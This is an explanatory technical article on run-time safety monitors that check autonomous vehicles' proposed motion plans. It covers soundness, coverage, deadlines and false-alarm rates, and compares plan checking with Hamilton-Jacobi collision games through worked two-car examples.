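# Run-time safety monitors for motion plans in autonomous vehicles

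## What a plan monitor does and where it sits in a self-driving car

A run-time safety monitor for motion plans, or plan monitor, is software in an automated vehicle that checks each proposed motion and accepts or rejects it before the vehicle can carry it out. It runs separately from the planner, the software that decides where to drive and how fast. Engineers call the automated vehicle the ego vehicle to distinguish it from the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. A candidate plan is a proposed motion awaiting approval, and it gives the ego vehicle's position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds.

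Designers hope that checking a proposed motion is easier than planning a good one, so that the monitor can be small enough to trust. Whether checking is easier depends on what they must assume about other road users.

### From sensors to steering

Self-driving software traditionally runs in four stages. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar (laser scanner) returns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go. Planning chooses a motion for the self-driving car (the ego vehicle), and control turns that motion into steering, throttle and brake commands. NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, describes a classical planning step in its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*. The software finds a set of trajectories, scores them and passes the best one to vehicle control.

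The chain runs over and over, and each pass from fresh sensor data to a new plan is called a planning cycle. The stretch of future that the plan covers is its horizon. For example, the NVIDIA driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes 99 milliseconds to output 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, which cover a little over six seconds of driving. A car that replans at about that rate drives only the first tenth of a second of each plan before the next one replaces it. A monitor still needs to check more than the beginning of the plan, because a fast car can pass the last point at which braking would help while the road directly ahead of it is still empty.

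Alpamayo-R1 is an end-to-end system, meaning that engineers train neural networks jointly to turn raw sensor data into vehicle motion, without hand-built interfaces between the steps. Some end-to-end designs keep recognisable perception and prediction modules and train them together. Others are monolithic, with a single network that outputs a trajectory or a control command. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) points out that monolithic models output no explicit predictions of what other road users will do. A monitor placed after such a model has to get information about the surrounding traffic from other software.

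### Two cars in one lane

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) behind another car going at the same speed, with 30 metres between the ego vehicle's front bumper and the other car's rear bumper. Both cars are 5 metres long. The candidate plan is to hold 20 m/s for the next six seconds.

Suppose the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², the limit Pek, Koschi and Althoff use for vehicles in their tests in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. After one second it will have covered between 16 metres (full braking) and 24 metres (full acceleration), and its speed will be between 12 and 28 m/s. Its forward reachable set at one second is the set of combinations of position and speed it can have at that moment. The behaviour set is the set of motions the calculation allows for, here any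 that stay in the lane and within the 8 m/s² limit.

To check for a collision, the monitor needs the occupancy, which is the area of road that the car may cover at a given time, including the car's dimensions. After one second, the front car's occupancy runs from 46 to 59 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's initial front bumper position. After two seconds, it runs from 54 to 91 metres. Its length nearly triples in that second, and this growth makes it harder to look far ahead.

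If the ego vehicle follows its plan exactly, it occupies the stretch from 35 to 40 metres at two seconds, so there is no overlap yet. But if the front car brakes fully, it stops after 2.5 seconds with its rear bumper at 55 metres, and the ego vehicle gets there at 2.75 seconds. The plan therefore fails over the full six seconds. This is awkward because people ordinarily follow at a distance of one and a half seconds, and a monitor that required six clear seconds would constantly reject such plans.

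### A proposer, a checker and a fallback

A monitor can check only the first part of a plan if it keeps an escape manoeuvre ready. Pek and colleagues do this with a safety layer between the planner and the controller, which needs only the planned trajectories and the detected obstacles. In each cycle, the layer computes where the other road users could be. It then takes the first part of the candidate plan and attaches a fail-safe trajectory that brings the ego vehicle to a safe state, for example by braking or swerving onto the shoulder. It checks whether this combined motion, with an allowance for steering and braking errors, overlaps any place the others could occupy. If there is no overlap, the car may drive the first part, and the layer stores the fail-safe trajectory. If the layer finds no valid combination, the car executes the previously stored fail-safe trajectory.

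In the two-car example, the ego vehicle could follow its plan for half a second (10 metres) and then brake at 8 m/s² to a stop (another 25 metres). It would stop at 35 metres, 20 metres short of the closest point where the front car could stop, so the monitor accepts the plan. If the front car brakes hard in the meantime and no new combination passes, the ego vehicle still has a stored manoeuvre that allows for that braking. This result depends on the ego vehicle's own brakes. At 4 m/s², the same manoeuvre would end at 60 metres, and the ego vehicle would hit the front car.

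This appeals to manufacturers because nobody has to trust the planner. Engineers can rewrite it or replace it with a neural network, and the layer below will still check its output. Pek and colleagues argue that the planner then needs no safety certification of its own, and that their prototype modules, at a few thousand lines of code, are small enough for companies to prove correct against a specification with existing tools. However, the guarantee covers only road users that perception has detected, and only motions inside the behaviour set.

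The arrangement is older than self-driving cars. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture for control systems with software too complicated to verify. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, with a simple, well-understood controller as backup. Decision logic switches to the backup while the backup can still return the machine to safe operation. Simplex logic usually checks the machine's current state, whereas a plan monitor checks the motion explicitly planned for the future.

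The other half of the idea came from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that took shape around 2000. Proving a program correct for every possible input is often infeasible, but a monitor can check the current execution against a formal specification. Similarly, because nobody can list in advance all the situations a car will meet, Pek and colleagues verify each one as it arises.

### What testing, emergency braking and hardware monitors leave open

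Testing before deployment estimates how often a whole system fails, but it cannot show whether the car's current plan is one of the failures. It also requires a great deal of driving. Pek and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car needs 440 million test kilometres to show, with 95% confidence, that it drives better than people do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and would have to start again after each major software change. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company has driven over 320 million kilometres, but Waymo keeps retraining its models, so no single version has driven close to that distance.

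Pek and colleagues also estimate that there are about 10⁸² distinct traffic situations. They describe a scene with ten other road users and five lanes using 63 variables, and allow each variable 20 values. The count is crude, since many of those scenes would look identical to any driver, but even three values per variable would give about 10³⁰ scenes. Simulation is faster and cheaper than driving but may not be realistic, and neither method can cover every scenario even within a small operating area, according to Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*.

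Automatic emergency braking, like a plan monitor, acts during the drive, and people easily confuse the two. In its usual form, emergency braking measures the distance and closing speed to an obstacle ahead and brakes when a crash is imminent. It does not check the planner's proposed motion. Suppose the planner in the example proposes to close the gap from 30 metres to 5 and stay there at 20 m/s. Once the car has settled at 5 metres, the closing speed is zero, and emergency braking has little to react to until the front car brakes. By then it may be too late, because with equally good brakes and a delay of half a second, the ego vehicle needs 10 metres more than the front car to stop. A plan monitor can reject the proposal while the gap is still 30 metres.

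Other monitors check the equipment for faults, such as a camera that has gone dark or a processor that returns corrupted results. Cars carry many of them; NVIDIA (2025) advertises more than 22,000 "platform safety monitors" in a product brief. The main standard for these faults is ISO 26262. Zhao and colleagues note that it covers known component failures but not the risks of driving when nothing in the vehicle is failing. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers those risks. For example, the planner might propose driving 5 metres behind the car in front even though every sensor and chip in the ego vehicle is working properly.

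### Why learned planners raised the need

An engineer can see why a classical planner chose a trajectory. The planner scores each candidate, typically with a weighted sum of penalties for things such as closeness to other road users, harsh braking and straying from the lane, and chooses the one with the lowest total. The engineer can read each term in that sum. The terms explain the choice but fall well short of proving it safe, because all the candidates may have been bad or somebody may have chosen a poor weight.

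Learned planners gradually weakened that argument. The network in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021) still produced a cost for each location the car could reach within the horizon, and the planner still picked the lowest-cost trajectory. An engineer could look at the costs but could no longer derive them from a written formula. Alpamayo-R1 generates its trajectory directly, along with a written chain of reasoning. The paper mentions run-time safety cross-checks as a possible use for this text, which seems plausible, but the text and the trajectory can disagree. NVIDIA trained the model to make them match and reports a 37% improvement in consistency, so they must have disagreed fairly often before that training.

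*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) argues that when an end-to-end system has no interpretable modules to check, there is a greater need to show that the motion plan itself is safe. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) describes industry software as already relying on a secondary fail-safe system to catch perception mistakes. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), developers of many vehicles use learned methods only for higher-level choices, such as which manoeuvre to make, and keep conventional software underneath as a safeguard. Waymo and NVIDIA have gone further and let a learned model produce the trajectory.

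### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a generative model on board the car that produces trajectories and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies them. The company's underlying model also produces structured outputs, such as objects and elements of the road map, partly so that software can validate its behaviour during the drive. These outputs give a checker more to work with than the trajectory, which is all a monolithic network provides.

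In August 2026 Waymo added that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and that it is "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This departs from the Simplex design, where the checker was trusted over the planner because it was simple. A learned checker may well catch more problems, but nobody can verify it by reading a few thousand lines of code.

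It is also unclear how separate the validation layer is from the network that generates the plan. The December description lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same decoder that generates the trajectories. If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, one error in the shared network could corrupt both the plan and the check. Waymo reports over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system, and the validation layer's contribution to it is unknown.

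NVIDIA's published design is more traditional. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) describes software that pairs an end-to-end driving system with a "parallel classical safety stack". The software is being used first in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where NVIDIA classes it as level 2 driver assistance, so a human driver still supervises. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the CES technology show in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches back to the simpler stack when the system is not very confident (TechInformed, 2026).

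Checking a network's confidence differs from checking its plan, since a network can be highly confident about a trajectory that ends in a collision. Huang did not say which of the two the evaluator does. A diagram in the 2025 product brief shows something closer to a plan monitor, in which either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan controls the car. NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its newer Halos operating system as deterministic, rule-based functions, but the examples it names are driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning. In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA promises "independent safety checks" on the Alpamayo model but does not describe them.

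None of these descriptions gives the monitor's behaviour set, how far ahead it checks, what share of plans it rejects or how long it takes to check a plan. An outsider can tell that both companies consider such a component worth having, but cannot judge its soundness, timeliness or coverage.

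## Setting the requirements: soundness, timeliness and coverage

A plan monitor can err by accepting an unsafe plan (a false negative) or by rejecting a safe one (a false positive, or false alarm). Soundness rules out false negatives, and permissiveness rules out false positives. Both definitions depend on what counts as safe.

Let B be the behaviour set. A plan p is safe if the ego vehicle can drive it without a collision whichever behaviour in B the other road users choose. Then:

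- The monitor is sound if accept(p) implies that p is safe for every behaviour in B.
- The monitor is permissive if p being safe for every behaviour in B implies accept(p).

Soundness and permissiveness are each trivial to achieve alone. A monitor that rejects every plan is sound, because it never accepts an unsafe one, but it prevents the car from driving. Accepting every plan makes a monitor perfectly permissive but provides no protection. A supplier's promise of soundness therefore means little unless the supplier also says how permissive the monitor is.

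It is harder for a monitor to catch every unsafe plan and also raise no false alarms. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program-checking tool can avoid both kinds of error on any sufficiently interesting question. But the theorem covers arbitrary programs, and a few seconds of driving can be much simpler. In the two-car example, the front car can stop as close as 55 metres ahead. Any manoeuvre that ends beyond that point hits it in at least one permitted behaviour, while driving for half a second and then braking fully never does. A monitor can get this case exactly right. False alarms appear when the monitor has to approximate. Pek and colleagues deliberately compute sets that are slightly too large, because sets that are too small would make the monitor unsound.

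### Two opposite uses of "sound"

Pek and colleagues call their overlap check sound because any motion that passes it is safe, which is the usual meaning of the word in formal verification. Chakraborty and colleagues use the word the other way round. They call a monitor complete if it flags all unsafe plans and sound if it flags no safe ones, so when they report better soundness, they mean fewer false alarms.

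Both groups use the terms correctly. In logic, a method is sound if all its conclusions are true, and complete if it reaches every true conclusion. The two usages differ because they assume the monitor draws different conclusions. A monitor that concludes "this plan is safe" is sound if it accepts no unsafe plan, while one that concludes "this plan is unsafe" is sound if it raises no false alarm. So Chakraborty and colleagues use "completeness" for soundness in the formal sense, and "soundness" for permissiveness.

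Meyer gives an example from software in which a tool wrongly labels a piece of code as unreachable. If the tool only warns programmers about bad style, the label is a false alarm and the tool is, in Meyer's terms, incomplete. If the tool is a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same mistake breaks the program and the compiler is unsound.

Even people who write about the same kind of tool disagree about what "sound" means. Meyer calls a program checker sound if it reports all errors. In the coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), such a checker is complete, and a sound one raises no false alarms. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) is stricter than either. Its monitors can give a yes or no verdict on a running system, and a monitor is sound only if every yes and every no is correct however the run continues. A sound monitor may also give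 no verdict for a while. A car cannot wait for one, so its designers have to decide what happens when no verdict comes.

A buyer can avoid the whole problem by asking for "no missed unsafe plans" or "few false alarms" and leaving the word "sound" out.

### What a guarantee assumes

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) guarantees safety "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors". Engineers choose those behaviours, so the guarantee depends on their choices.

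Suppose the designers, to reduce false alarms, assume that the front car will never brake harder than 4 m/s². The planner proposes to follow it at 5 metres, with both cars at 20 m/s. The monitor checks the worst case allowed by this assumption, in which the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the ego vehicle drives on for half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The gap never falls below 4 metres, so the monitor accepts the plan. Then a child runs into the road and the front driver brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle starts braking half a second later and hits the front car one second after that, with a closing speed of 4 m/s (14 km/h). The monitor worked as designed, but it was sound only for front-car braking of up to 4 m/s².

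The narrow set is appealing because it lets the ego vehicle follow at a distance of little more than 1 metre, while the wider set requires 10 metres.

Pek and colleagues reduce the problem by dropping assumptions that prove false. They start by assuming, for example, that nobody reverses in a lane or moves into a lane of oncoming traffic. If a road user does either, they predict that road user's motion with a less restrictive model. This works well when the violation happens far away. At 5 metres, it would have prevented the crash only if the ego vehicle had detected the hard braking and started to brake hard itself within a quarter of a second.

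*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* sets "legal safety" as the goal, meaning that the ego vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other people do within the traffic rules. That seems a reasonable guarantee to offer a regulator, although passengers also care about accidents that other people cause.

Some assumptions concern the ego vehicle's own software. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) starts from proofs about a simplified model of the controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system. A monitor then checks whether the real controller stays within set accuracy limits of the model, since the proofs apply to the real car only while it does.

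### Four kinds of coverage

Coverage is how much the monitor takes into account of what can go wrong. The behaviour set is only part of this, but engineers can measure its coverage as a percentage. Chakraborty and colleagues count the share of recorded futures that fall inside their predicted sets and aim for 95%. One future in twenty may fall outside, though most of those will not end in a collision. The 95% figure holds only for driving that resembles their calibration data.

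The monitor must also detect the road users around the vehicle. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of test drives in which the automated system disengaged. Faults accounted for 14% of the disengagements, and 69% came from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a system that is working as built, such as failing to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian. A distance is a useful way to state this kind of coverage. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* reports that its monitor detected every relevant light within 76 metres, but had trouble telling neighbouring signals apart at less than 25 metres.

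Coverage also includes rules and hazards other than collisions. The monitor in Mehmed's thesis *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (2020) checks that a trajectory neither hits an obstacle nor leaves the road. A plan to run a red light at an empty junction would pass both checks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests faults that send a vehicle into a restricted zone, where it may break a rule without hitting anything.

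Finally, a monitor can check too little of the plan, as it would if it checked only the first two seconds in the two-car example. Requiring every accepted motion to end in a safe state solves this problem, but someone has to define a safe state for each kind of road. Hanselaar and colleagues note that a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state.

### The deadline

A correct verdict is useless if it arrives after the last moment at which a safe alternative could start. Hanselaar and colleagues call that moment the last safe intervention time. To find it, they cut the planned trajectory at some time θ, attach an emergency manoeuvre and check the combined motion for unreasonable risk. The latest θ that passes is the deadline, and if none passes, the car must act at once.

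In the two-car example, suppose the front car starts braking fully with a gap of 30 metres. The ego vehicle covers 20 metres for every second it waits, plus 25 metres while it brakes, and it has to stop within 55 metres:

20θ + 25 < 55, so θ < 1.5 seconds.

At a gap of 10 metres, the same calculation gives half a second. The car has to detect the braking, get a verdict and build up brake pressure within that time. Hanselaar and colleagues reserve 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for the delay in the car's machinery.

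The deadline depends on which evasive manoeuvres engineers count. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines "time to react" as the latest moment at which at least one manoeuvre from a chosen list, such as braking, steering or accelerating hard, can still avoid the collision. Adding swerving to the list can make the deadline later, but engineers should add it only if the car's fallback can swerve and a check has confirmed that the space alongside is free.

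*Forecast Horizon for Automated Safety Actions in Automated Driving Systems* (Mehmed, Antlanger and colleagues, 2019) examines how early the system must identify a hazard for a safety action to succeed, and uses the result to recommend speed limits for different road conditions. This is useful when the sensors' range cannot be extended, since the car can still slow down.

Designers can also make a late verdict harmless by having the car store a fail-safe trajectory and treat a plan as rejected if the monitor does not return a verdict in time. A slow computer then causes false alarms but does not make the monitor unsound.

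### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a monitor gives ten verdicts a second and one verdict in a thousand is a false alarm. If the false alarms are independent, one comes every 100 seconds on average, or 36 an hour. They probably are not independent, because consecutive verdicts concern almost the same scene. If they come in runs of ten, a run starts about every 17 minutes, which is still far too often if each run makes the car brake.

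Now suppose that one plan in 100,000 is unsafe, and that the monitor gets 1% of unsafe plans and 1% of safe plans wrong. Ten million plans, or about 278 hours of driving, include 100 unsafe ones, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also rejects 99,999 safe plans. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

P(unsafe | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001.

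Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Catching the last unsafe plan would hardly change that proportion. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 would make about half the alarms real.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and concluded that false alarms were its limiting factor. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms. A driverless car has no such person and may brake at every alarm. Hanselaar and colleagues warn that a false alarm then reduces safety as well as convenience, because the fallback manoeuvre is harsh.

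Because unsafe plans are rare, Meyer's numerical measure of soundness, the share of accepted cases that are fine, is also useless for judging a monitor. If one plan in 100,000 is unsafe, a monitor that accepts every plan scores 99.999%. Buyers need to know what share of the unsafe plans the monitor catches.

Test sets can mislead when unsafe plans are much more common in them than on the road. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a driving model's written reasoning with its trajectory, on 9 unsafe trajectories and 91 safe ones. The configuration with the fewest false alarms still raised 18. If one plan in 100,000 on the road were unsafe, a monitor with that false alarm rate could catch every unsafe plan and still only about one in 20,000 of its alarms would be correct. Nine unsafe cases are also too few to show that a monitor rarely misses unsafe plans. At 95% confidence,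 a monitor that caught all nine could still be missing more than a quarter of them in general. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 independent unsafe cases with no misses.

However, the car does not have to brake every time the monitor rejects a plan. In the two-car example, the car has approval for half a second of driving before its fail-safe braking begins. At ten verdicts a second, the monitor can still accept a new plan at any of the next four verdicts. Only a run of false alarms makes the car brake, so engineers should limit unnecessary interventions per hour as well as false alarms per verdict. One unnecessary intervention per 100 hours would be one in 3.6 million verdicts.

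### Which requirements conflict

Widening the behaviour set protects against more surprises but causes more false alarms. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, a monitor using worst-case sets caught every unsafe plan but rejected over 40% of the safe ones. That figure may slightly overstate the false alarms, because the test counted a plan as safe if nothing went wrong in the recording, and some of those plans may have been safe only because nobody happened to brake hard. Looking further ahead also causes false alarms, since the sets grow with time. More exact calculations can shrink the sets, but they leave less time before the deadline.

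Better information can reduce missed detections and false alarms at the same time. In *Drive the Thoughts*, monitors that accounted for lanes caught more unsafe trajectories than those that did not, and generally raised fewer false alarms.

More information usually means more software, though, and that software has to be trusted. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) argues that a monitor should be verifiable, honest (it intervenes only when necessary) and sound, but that a conventional design can have only two of the three. Soundness here includes some coverage, since the monitor must keep the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions. Its example is a lidar monitor in snow. A monitor that brakes only when at least 10% of the laser points come back from something close can miss a motorcycle, but a much more sensitive one brakes for snowflakes. Filtering out the snow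 would solve this, but the filter is probably too complicated to verify.

Chow and colleagues get around the problem by letting the main driving software do the filtering. It passes the monitor a selection of lidar points, signed by the sensor so that nobody can fake them, and the monitor checks only that they cover the lane ahead densely enough. They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to simulate snow. The argument that a conventional monitor can have only two of the three properties is informal, and better verification tools could weaken it. For now, it is a good reason to state how much of the perception software a monitor's guarantee relies on.

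### Writing the requirement down

A requirement for the ego vehicle in the two-car example might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Motion checked | First 0.5 s of the plan, then braking at 8 m/s² to a stop | Brake tests, including on wet roads |
| Behaviour set | The front car stays in its lane and brakes or accelerates at up to 8 m/s² | Records of real braking |
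| Road users and area | Every vehicle in the lane up to 100 m ahead | Detection tests in rain, snow and darkness |
| Rules and hazards | No collision, no leaving the road, no running a red light | Review against traffic law |
| End state | At a standstill, somewhere a car may safely stop | Map of permitted stopping places |
| Deadline | Verdict within 0.1 s; no verdict counts as a rejection | Worst-case timing on the car's own computer |
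| Missed unsafe plans | None within the behaviour set; under 1% in realistic crash tests | Proof for the first; at least 300 unsafe cases for the second |
| Unnecessary braking | At most once in 100 hours | Long drives in ordinary traffic |
| Broken assumptions | If the front car exceeds 8 m/s², widen its behaviour set at the next verdict | Tests that break each assumption on purpose |

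## Choosing the question: checking one plan or solving a collision game

The sample requirement fixes the ego vehicle's motion (half a second of the plan, then full braking) and lets only the front car's motion vary. Much of the research on vehicle safety starts instead from a collision game, in which both drivers choose their actions as they go and one tries to cause a crash. The two problems are easy to confuse because both involve a worst case and use reachable sets, but they can have opposite answers for the same scene. A monitor that solves the game instead of checking the plan will accept some unsafe plans.

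### The two questions

As before, p is the candidate plan and B the behaviour set. Let T be the horizon, E(p, t) the ego vehicle's occupancy at time t if it follows p, and O(b, t) the other vehicle's occupancy if it behaves according to b. The plan passes if:

For every b in B and every t between 0 and T, E(p, t) and O(b, t) do not overlap.

The planner has already supplied the ego vehicle's motion, so the check does not quantify over it. A single b that leads to an overlap is enough to reject the plan.

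In the game, nobody supplies a plan. Each side has a strategy, which is a rule for choosing steering and acceleration from everything that has happened so far. The ego vehicle wins from a given starting state if:

There is an ego strategy such that, for every opponent strategy and every t between 0 and T, the two vehicles do not overlap.

The game is a more lenient test than the check, even though its opponent can react. Reacting doesn't help the opponent against a fixed plan, because any reaction is still one of the motions in B, which the check already covers. The ego vehicle, however, benefits greatly from being free to choose.

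If p passes the check against every b in B, and the opponent can produce only motions in B, then the ego vehicle can win the game up to time T by following p whatever the opponent does. Any opponent strategy produces some motion b in B, and the check has shown that b never overlaps p during that time.

The proof holds only if both calculations use the same assumptions. If engineers check plans against front-car braking of up to 4 m/s² but solve the game for 8 m/s², the monitor can accept a plan in a state from which the game's opponent can force a collision.

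### Two plans from the same state

The reverse does not hold, because the ego vehicle can have an easy escape while its planner proposes something else. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a car doing 15 m/s that may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the front car brakes fully, it stops in 15²/16 = 14.1 metres, so its rear bumper can come to rest no closer than 54.1 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's starting position.

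Plan A holds 20 m/s for 1 second and then brakes at 6 m/s² to a stop. It needs 20 + 20²/12 = 53.3 metres, so the monitor accepts it with 0.7 metres to spare. (The ego vehicle is the faster of the two until it stops, so the gap is smallest at the end.)

Plan B holds 20 m/s for 1.5 seconds and then brakes in the same way. It needs 63.3 metres, so the monitor rejects it. Under this plan, if the front car braked fully, the ego vehicle would hit it after about 3.1 seconds at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h).

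A checker that relies on a single prediction would classify Plan B as safe. If the front car holds its speed, as predicted, the gap never falls below 30 metres.

The state is also safe in the game, because immediate braking at 8 m/s² stops the ego vehicle in 25 metres, with 29 metres to spare. This only means that a safe manoeuvre exists, and Plan B is a different one. A monitor that accepted every plan from a winning state would accept Plan B and also a plan to accelerate into the front car.

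In some states the ego vehicle can win the game even though no fixed plan would pass. Suppose the road splits around a traffic island, a cyclist ahead may take either side, and the ego vehicle is too close to slow down in time. Any plan that commits to one side fails, because the cyclist may take that side too. But if the ego vehicle has enough room to see which side the cyclist takes before choosing, it can take the other.

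### What the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation returns

Engineers often solve collision games with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from collisions to the states that lead to them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains how the method turns the question of whether the opponent can force a collision into a number, V. For two vehicles, V can be the smallest distance between them when both sides play as well as possible. If V is negative, they collide.

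V obeys the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, write it in this form, with slightly different letters:

∂V/∂t + min{0, max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(z, u, d)} = 0, with V(z, 0) = ℓ(z)

- z is the joint state of both vehicles. For two cars in one lane, it consists of the gap and the two speeds.
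- u is the ego vehicle's control and d is the opponent's, each within its own limits.
- f(z, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes under those controls, so ∇V · f is the rate at which the movement of the cars changes V.
- The maximum and minimum represent the contest. The ego vehicle picks u to keep V high, and the opponent picks d to bring it down.
- The "min{0, …}" stops V from rising as the horizon lengthens. Without it, a collision halfway through would not count if the vehicles had separated again by the end.
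- ℓ(z) is the current distance between the vehicles, negative if they overlap. With no time left to play, V equals ℓ.

A solver starts from V = ℓ at t = 0 and steps backwards to t = −T.

The order of the maximum and minimum determines what each side knows. The minimum is on the inside, so the opponent picks d after seeing the ego vehicle's current u. Bansal and colleagues prevent the opponent from using future values of u by restricting it to non-anticipative strategies, which respond identically to two ego control signals until the moment they differ. Real drivers can't instantly see another car's control inputs, but the assumption covers bad luck, because a driver could make the worst available reply by chance.

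In the solution, the states where V is below zero are those from which the opponent can force a collision within T seconds. Together they form the backward reachable tube. The solution also gives each side's best controls, which are the u and d that attain the maximum and minimum.

For two cars in one lane that can both brake at 8 m/s², the answer is short enough to check by hand. Let g be the gap, v the ego vehicle's speed and w the front car's speed, with v at least as large as w. If the horizon is long enough for both cars to stop:

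V = g − (v² − w²)/16

With this V, the expression ∇V · f becomes (w − v) − (v/8)u + (w/8)d. The ego vehicle maximizes it with u = −8 and the front car minimizes it with d = −8, so the best control for both is full braking. The expression then equals zero, as the equation requires once a longer horizon no longer changes V.

In the example, V = 40 − 175/16 = 29.1 metres. At these speeds the front car can force a collision only if the gap is below 10.9 metres.

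### Several safety concepts in one framework

Leung and colleagues show that several well-known definitions of an unsafe state can be derived from this equation. The definitions differ in which side tries to avoid the collision and which controls each side may use. They include NVIDIA's Safety Force Field and Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, whose full formula also accounts for reaction time.

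The table applies the definitions to the example state over six seconds. The assumed safety procedures in the Safety Force Field are braking at 6 to 8 m/s². The assumed braking under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is 6 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the front car. The last row adds the plan check for comparison.

| Concept | Ego vehicle | Other vehicle | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
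| Worst-case game | Any feasible control, chosen to avoid a collision | Any feasible control, chosen to cause one | Safe, 29.1 m at the closest |
| Intersection of forward reachable sets | Any feasible control, chosen to cause a collision | Any feasible control, chosen to cause a collision | Unsafe, the cars could meet after 1.9 s |
| Safety Force Field | Whichever safety procedure is worst | Whichever safety procedure is worst | Safe, 20.7 m at the closest |
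| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | One fixed deceleration | One fixed deceleration | Safe, 20.7 m at the closest |
| Constant motion | Keeps its speed and steering | Keeps its speed and steering | Safe for six seconds, collision after eight |
| Plan check | Follows the plan | Any motion in the behaviour set, chosen to cause a collision | Plan A safe, Plan B unsafe |

The row on forward reachable sets is easy to misread, because engineers also describe plan monitors as checking reachable sets for an intersection. In Leung and colleagues' version, both vehicles' controls are free, so the state fails because the ego vehicle could accelerate at 8 m/s² into a braking car, even though no planner has proposed doing so. A plan monitor assumes the ego vehicle follows its plan and expands only the other vehicle's reachable set, so Plan A passes in the same state.

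This difference affects how to read complaints that forward sets are too cautious. *DualShield* (2026), which presents a game-based method for driving in interactive traffic, argues that games give tighter guarantees than many forward methods because they account for how each side responds. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, likewise find forward sets overly conservative when road users interact. Both papers have a point if the aim is to judge a state, since the game allows for the ego vehicle braking. But that same allowance leads to the wrong answer when judging Plan B.

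Leung and colleagues also use the framework to express who is responsible for avoiding a crash. In a merging example, they reduce the steering and acceleration limits of the car already in the lane. They cap the merging car's speed but leave it its full range of controls. These limits substantially change the unsafe set. They chose such limits by hand and suggest learning them from data. A plan check also depends on this choice, because the limits on the other car define the set of behaviours the check considers.

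### When forward reachable sets give a valid answer

Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* shows which questions each kind of reachable set can settle. A reach set contains the states at one exact time, and a reach tube contains the states at any time up to then. Engineers can compute either forwards from the starting states or backwards from the unsafe ones.

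Mitchell calls inputs worst-case if safety has to hold whatever values they take. For these inputs, all four constructions give the right answer, as long as engineers compute the reach sets for every time up to the horizon. Inputs are best-case if someone can choose them to stay safe, and then only the backward reach tube always gives the right answer.

In a plan check, the ego vehicle's plan is already fixed and the other road users supply worst-case inputs. Forward sets are therefore valid, and Pek and colleagues can use them in their safety layer. In the collision game, the ego vehicle's control is a best-case input, so the solver has to compute the backward tube. Mitchell notes that the same restriction applies when best-case and worst-case inputs compete.

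Mitchell's example shows how badly forward sets can fail. An object moves right at speed 1 and can move up or down at speeds up to 1. It starts somewhere between x = 0 and x = 2, and an obstacle lies between x = 5 and x = 7. The forward tube contains every point that the object reaches from somewhere in the starting area, whatever control it uses.

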